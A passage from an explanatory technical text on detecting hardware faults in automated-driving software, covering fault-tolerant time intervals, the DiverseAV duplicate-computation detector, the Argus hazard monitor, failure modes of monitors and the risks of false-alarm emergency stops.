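Sensitivity results help to decide where to put a fault detector and what it should monitor. In Autoware, errors from some of the last planning and control nodes usually reached the actuators, so a check at those nodes would cover many dangerous errors. Most of the critical faults in Apollo made the car accelerate or lose track of a pedestrian, so the throttle and the list of obstacles are obvious candidates for monitoring.

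A detector could also run more checks at some moments than at others. The 460 hazardous faults that Jha and colleagues found with DriveFI all occurred in about 1% of the scenes. Jha later proposed a monitor that tracks only the few road users who remove most of the car's safe paths. In Argoverse, a collection of recorded drives, at least 90% of road users removed none of the car's safe paths, and a road user at the 99th percentile removed 40%.

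### How long a car can tolerate a fault

The speed a detector needs depends on the fault-tolerant time interval, a term from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. It is the time a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs. Detection and recovery both have to fit into it:

time to spare = time from fault to hazard − detection time − time for braking or handover

In an invented example, a car follows a lorry at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind it. A fault opens the throttle, and the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Suppose the hazard begins when the time gap falls below 1.5 seconds. After 2 seconds, the car is travelling at 24 metres per second and is 36 metres behind the lorry, so the time gap is exactly 1.5 seconds. The interval between the fault and the hazard is therefore 2 seconds.

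Suppose a hazard begins 2 seconds after a fault. If a detector needs 0.3 seconds and a backup system needs another 0.5 seconds to close the throttle and apply the brakes, 1.2 seconds remain. If the detector instead alerts a driver who needs 1.75 seconds to perceive the danger, the hazard begins 0.05 seconds before the driver perceives it.

The interval, like sensitivity, depends on the driving state. If the lorry were 60 metres ahead, the same fault would take about 4.2 seconds to become a hazard, and the driver would have about 2 seconds left to respond.

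Steering faults leave less time. In *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues (2017) measured this time for automated steering in Dynacar, a vehicle dynamics simulator. They simulated a bend at a city intersection, taken at up to 45 kilometres per hour. The car was 1.19 metres wide and the lane 2.5 metres, so the car could drift (2.5 − 1.19) / 2 = 0.655 metres before leaving the lane. The team injected faults of different durations into the satellite position and the steering command. A run failed if the car drifted more than 0.655 metres or the steering reached the end of its range.

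The steering tolerated a permanent failure of satellite positioning for 177 milliseconds, during which a car at 45 kilometres per hour travels 2.2 metres. The paper also gives worst-case intervals of 645 milliseconds for faults in the steering and 625 milliseconds for faults in the output of the module that collects sensor data. The satellite position passes through that same module, but the paper does not explain why 625 milliseconds is so much longer than 177.

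All three intervals are shorter than the one second the team assumed a driver needs to take over. The 0.3-second detector from the example would also be too slow for the positioning failure. Switching off the steering in the middle of a bend is not a solution either. Uriagereka and colleagues therefore argue that such functions must be fail-operational, meaning a redundant part or an alternative function keeps the car under control after a fault.

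### Two copies that process alternate frames

A common way to detect hardware errors is lockstep, in which two processor cores run the same program and a circuit compares their results. Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues write in *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems* that ISO 26262 requires independent redundancy for the most critical functions. The preferred form is lockstep with some diversity between the cores, but GPUs are not designed to support it.

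*Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) presents DiverseAV, a software alternative that needs fewer resources. DiverseAV runs two copies of a driving program on the same processors. One copy receives the even-numbered camera frames and the other the odd-numbered ones, and whichever copy has just received a frame sends the next command to the car. Because the scene hardly changes between frames, the two copies should produce similar commands.

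The detector first uses fault-free drives to set its thresholds. For each combination of speed and acceleration (or, for steering, turning rate and its change), the threshold is the largest difference between the two copies' throttle, brake or steering commands. On the road, the detector averages the difference over the last few frames and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold. The averaging is meant to filter out brief jumps when the car changes from accelerating to braking.

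Giving the two copies alternate frames helps detect permanent hardware faults. If both copies processed the same image on the same broken circuit, they would probably make the same mistake. Consecutive images look alike, but many of their bits differ. When a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96, for example, 18 of its 24 bits change. In real recordings, the median pixel changed by 8 bits from one frame to the next. A broken circuit therefore tends to affect the two copies differently.

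The team tested DiverseAV in CARLA with a camera-based network from the Learning by Cheating project. The three test situations were a vehicle ahead braking hard, another vehicle cutting in, and two vehicles colliding in front of the car. The team corrupted the result of one GPU instruction in each of 1,500 runs. In another 1,539 runs, they corrupted every result of one type of instruction to imitate a permanent fault.

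Only 6 of the transient faults caused a collision or took the car more than 2 metres off its normal course, compared with 31 of the permanent faults. Faults in the main processor either crashed the software or did no harm, probably because the network ran almost entirely on the GPU.

DiverseAV detected about 87% of the dangerous GPU faults, or about 32 of 37 runs. About 87% of its alarms were for dangerous faults, and the other 5 or so were for faults that turned out to be harmless. It raised no alarms in 150 fault-free runs, but these lasted only 30 to 60 seconds each, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as one false alarm every 25 to 50 minutes.

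Jha and colleagues put the probability of a missed hazardous fault at 0.001, based on 4 misses in 3,189 runs. This probability is low mainly because most of the injected faults were harmless. By the published detection rate, DiverseAV missed about one in eight of the dangerous faults. The 3,189 runs also appear to include the 150 fault-free runs.

According to the paper, the standard's highest safety level requires fewer than 10 remaining failures per billion hours for the car's main chip. If a chip had 100 dangerous silent errors per billion hours, DiverseAV would leave about 13, which is above that limit.

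The alarms came more than a second before the collision. Even if the brakes worked instantly, a car slowing at 7 metres per second squared could stop within the distance it would otherwise have covered in one second only if it was travelling at 50 kilometres per hour or less. The team assumed a backup system would bring the car to safety but did not test one.

### What the second copy costs and what it misses

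Each copy processed half the frames, 20 per second instead of 40, so adding the second copy doubled the memory use but raised the GPU load only from 14% to 15%. The car's path stayed within half a metre of the original. The savings may be smaller in a modular stack such as Apollo, where the planner runs at its own rate and has no frames to divide between copies. The team also notes that combining the commands of two such systems would be harder.

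For comparison, the researchers ran two complete copies on separate processors and sent every frame to both. This version detected 84% of the dangerous faults, but only 18% of its alarms were for dangerous faults. Two copies with identical input normally agree closely, so the thresholds are tight and many harmless errors exceed them. Comparing a single copy's command with its previous one worked worst. It detected 52% of the dangerous faults, and 17% of its alarms were for dangerous faults.

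"Harmless" here refers only to the test run. A permanent fault that does nothing in one minute of driving may still be dangerous later, so an alarm could be useful even though the study counts it as a mistake.

Some faults escape detection because they affect both copies. As with the duplicated programs in VAP, these include shared bugs and misleading sensor data. A permanent hardware fault can also push both commands in the same direction, as presumably happened in the missed cases. The study excluded sensor errors, recognition mistakes by the network and faults in memory.

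Damaged weights would be an interesting further test. Each copy has its own memory, so flipping bits in one copy's weights should make the commands diverge. An attacker would then have to damage both sets in similar ways to avoid detection. But if both copies loaded their weights from the same damaged file, they would produce the same wrong command.

### How Argus predicts hazards

Argus looks for danger in the planned path, whatever caused it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, connected it to three end-to-end models, TCP, UniAD and VAD. Its hazard monitor works in four steps:

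1. A separate perception network, BEVFormer, turns the camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above.
2. The monitor predicts the next three seconds. It assumes that the car follows its planned path, that other vehicles keep their current acceleration and steering, and that pedestrians walk straight on at the same speed.
3. It draws a box around every road user and enlarges the vehicles' boxes over time, up to twice the original size for other vehicles, because the prediction becomes less certain.
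4. If the car's box overlaps another, the monitor records a hazard, unless the predicted collision has moved further into the future since the previous frame.

The monitor also checks whether the car is about to run a stop sign or red light, or has stopped for no reason. With the settings used for UniAD, Argus takes control when at least four of the last five frames contain a collision or stop-signal hazard. It hands control back after 20 frames without a hazard.

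During a takeover, a simpler planner drives the car. It draws a curve to the next navigation point and searches a grid of one-metre squares for a way around obstacles. The speed comes from the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another vehicle:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to whatever is ahead and Δv how fast that gap is closing. The car brakes harder as s shrinks towards the desired gap s*. Argus applies the formula to the nearest vehicle, to anyone the car might hit and to any stop line, and uses the lowest resulting speed.

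The settings are unrealistic. Wang and colleagues set the minimum gap s₀ to 4 metres, the time T to 0.25 seconds, the maximum acceleration a to 11 metres per second squared and the comfortable braking rate b to 20, about twice the acceleration of gravity. At 15 metres per second towards a stationary car, s* is 4 + 3.75 + 7.6, or about 15.3 metres. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 16.1 metres to stop from that speed. The planner does slow down before the gap shrinks to s*, but only gently, so it would start braking hard very late.

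### How much Argus helps

The table gives the results on the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive. The last number in each cell is from tests in which the simulator gave Argus the true positions of all road users.

| Model | Driving score: alone / with Argus / with Argus and true positions | Collisions per kilometre: alone / with Argus / with Argus and true positions |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.3 / 60.2 / 64.7 | 8.2 / 4.3 / 4.2 |
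| UniAD | 44.6 / 68.6 / 75.9 | 10.7 / 4.9 / 3.9 |
| VAD | 43.3 / 67.0 / 71.5 | 10.7 / 5.2 / 4.1 |

Argus roughly halved the collision rate and reduced needless stops by about three quarters. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 150% in driving score, is less informative because it combines a 54% improvement on these routes with a 247% improvement on 20 long routes, where scores rose from less than 1 to about 2 out of 100.

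Argus took over before about 94% of violations, so it must often have reacted too late or in the wrong way. Failure to notice hazards therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the remaining collisions. Poor perception doesn't cause most of them either, because about four per kilometre still occurred when Argus was given every position. The paper's formal guarantee of safety assumes accurate perception and predictions, and covers only a defined set of hazards.

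About 36% of Argus's takeovers were unnecessary, and this share is hard to reduce without missing violations. In a test on ten routes, Argus caught every violation when it reacted to a single hazardous frame, but only 30% of its takeovers were necessary. When it waited for eight hazardous frames out of ten, 60% were necessary, but it missed half the violations and the driving score fell from 78.5 to 64.6.

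Computing time could make the delay much worse on the road. Four frames take 0.2 seconds at the simulator's 20 frames per second. But the hazard monitor takes about 365 milliseconds to process each frame, mostly because of BEVFormer, so four evaluations would take about 1.5 seconds, half of the three seconds it looks ahead. If the simulator waited for the software to finish, as is common in such tests, the results don't include the added computing time.

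The team tested Argus without injecting faults and places sensor faults and control delays outside its scope. Argus should still catch some effects of faults. If a flipped bit makes UniAD plan a path into another vehicle, Argus should detect the danger just as it would after an ordinary planning mistake. But Argus checks the path before the controller turns it into commands, so it would miss errors that arise in the controller or the steering command.

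### What each kind of check can see

In the first example of this subject, a bit flip changed the distance to a van from 40 metres to 80. A value limit would miss this error because 80 metres is an ordinary distance. In DiverseAV, the other copy would still register 40 metres, so the two throttle commands would probably diverge. Argus's own perception network would also still place the van at 40 metres, and Argus would react if the planned path led to a collision within three seconds.

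A plausibility check tests whether a value is physically possible. To move from 40 to 80 metres in a fifteenth of a second, the van would have to travel at about 600 metres per second relative to the car, so the check would reject the reading. If the wrong value persists, the next reading is also 80 metres and looks plausible because the distance has not changed. The check must therefore keep a record of the rejected jump or compare the distance with another sensor's reading.

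| Check | Fault caught | Fault missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value limits, as in Ranger | Bit flips that produce extreme values inside a network | Wrong values within the normal range, and many errors in the last layers | About 0.5% more computation |
| Duplicate computation, as in DiverseAV | Hardware faults that affect the two copies differently | Shared bugs, misleading sensor data, and hardware faults with similar effects on both copies | Twice the memory, with slightly more computation |
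| Physical plausibility | Impossible jumps in position or speed | Errors that grow slowly, and constant errors present from the start | Little computation, but the limits must suit every driving situation |
| Hazard prediction, as in Argus | Dangerous planned paths, whatever their cause | Errors in its own view of the road, and faults in later commands | A second perception network and a replacement planner |

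All four checks would have difficulty detecting the small position errors that RoboTack caused in Apollo if they relied on the altered camera images. A separate sensor would help more than another program working on the same images.

Checks also use time that the driving software needs. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a car has to process each camera frame within 33 milliseconds. Checking values against limits fits easily into this time. The Argus monitor takes longer, so it runs in parallel and its results describe a scene that is several frames old.

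### Monitors can fail too

A monitor is another component with its own faults. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with monitors that use machine learning: wrong predictions, decisions that engineers cannot explain, and models too slow for the car's deadlines. The training data also contains few examples of the rare failures that the monitor has to recognize.

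One common monitor design uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data. If the autoencoder reconstructs an input badly, the monitor treats the input as abnormal. But a powerful autoencoder may also reconstruct abnormal data well, in which case the monitor doesn't flag it.

INDRA, a monitor of this type for messages inside a car, detected more than 80% of many kinds of attack with a false-alarm rate below 1%. As with AD2's detector, even a low rate can mean frequent false alarms when a monitor checks many times per second.

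The larger problem is that a monitor may fail at the same time as the system it monitors. Suppose a driving system makes 10 dangerous errors per million hours, and its monitor misses 1% of them. If the failures are independent, 0.1 errors per million hours go undetected. If instead a tenth of the errors come from a dirty camera that also blinds the monitor, the monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest, for a total of 1.09 per million hours, about eleven times as many.

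*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) advises against assuming that components fail independently and recommends measuring how often they fail together. It also suggests using different training data and separate teams for development and testing. Redundant hardware can also fail together. *SafeDM* gives the example of a voltage drop that affects two redundant cores in the same way if they are in the same state. Its monitor measures how different the data and instructions in the two cores are, so that engineers know when they can trust a comparison between them.

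The cruise-control attacks on openpilot caused this kind of shared failure when the emergency brakes used the same camera as the driving system. A detection rate measured with random hardware faults is therefore weak evidence of protection against an attacker.

### When an emergency stop causes the crash

A monitor that can stop the car can also stop it unnecessarily. RoboTack exploited this by making harmless road users appear to be in the car's way. Wang and colleagues cite an entry in the AI Incident Database about a multi-car pile-up in a tunnel, allegedly caused by the sudden braking of a Tesla in self-driving mode. The allegation does not establish that a false alarm caused the braking.

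Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart. The first brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and the second brakes at the same rate 1.75 seconds later. The second car covers 35 metres before it begins to brake, so it hits the first. If the first car slows at only 2 metres per second squared and the second still brakes at 7, the second can stop without hitting it.

Braking may also be the wrong response to a real hazard. In one of Jha's examples, the only safe option is to steer to the right. For this reason, Argus can steer around an obstacle, and Jha proposes a separate controller that learns in simulation how to reduce a threat before it becomes an emergency. But other manoeuvres can also be dangerous, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

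Whether a detector makes a car safer depends on how often it raises false alarms and what the car does in response. In an invented example, hardware faults would cause 0.05 crashes per million hours, and a detector prevents 90% of them, or 0.045. If one unnecessary emergency stop in 1,000 causes a crash, the detector prevents more crashes than it causes only if it triggers fewer than 45 such stops per million hours, or about one every 22,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 67,000 hours of fault-free driving without a false alarm. DiverseAV's fault-free test runs total at most 2.5 hours.

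A gentler response makes the requirement much easier to meet. If only one unnecessary stop in 100,000 causes a crash, the detector can raise a false alarm about every 220 hours, and about 670 hours of driving without one would be enough to show that it meets this limit. But gentle braking takes longer, so the detector has to raise the alarm earlier. In the lorry example, the 1.2 seconds to spare could be used for gentler braking. The simulated car tolerated the steering failure for only 177 milliseconds, which leaves no time for that, and a redundant source of position would protect it better than an emergency stop.
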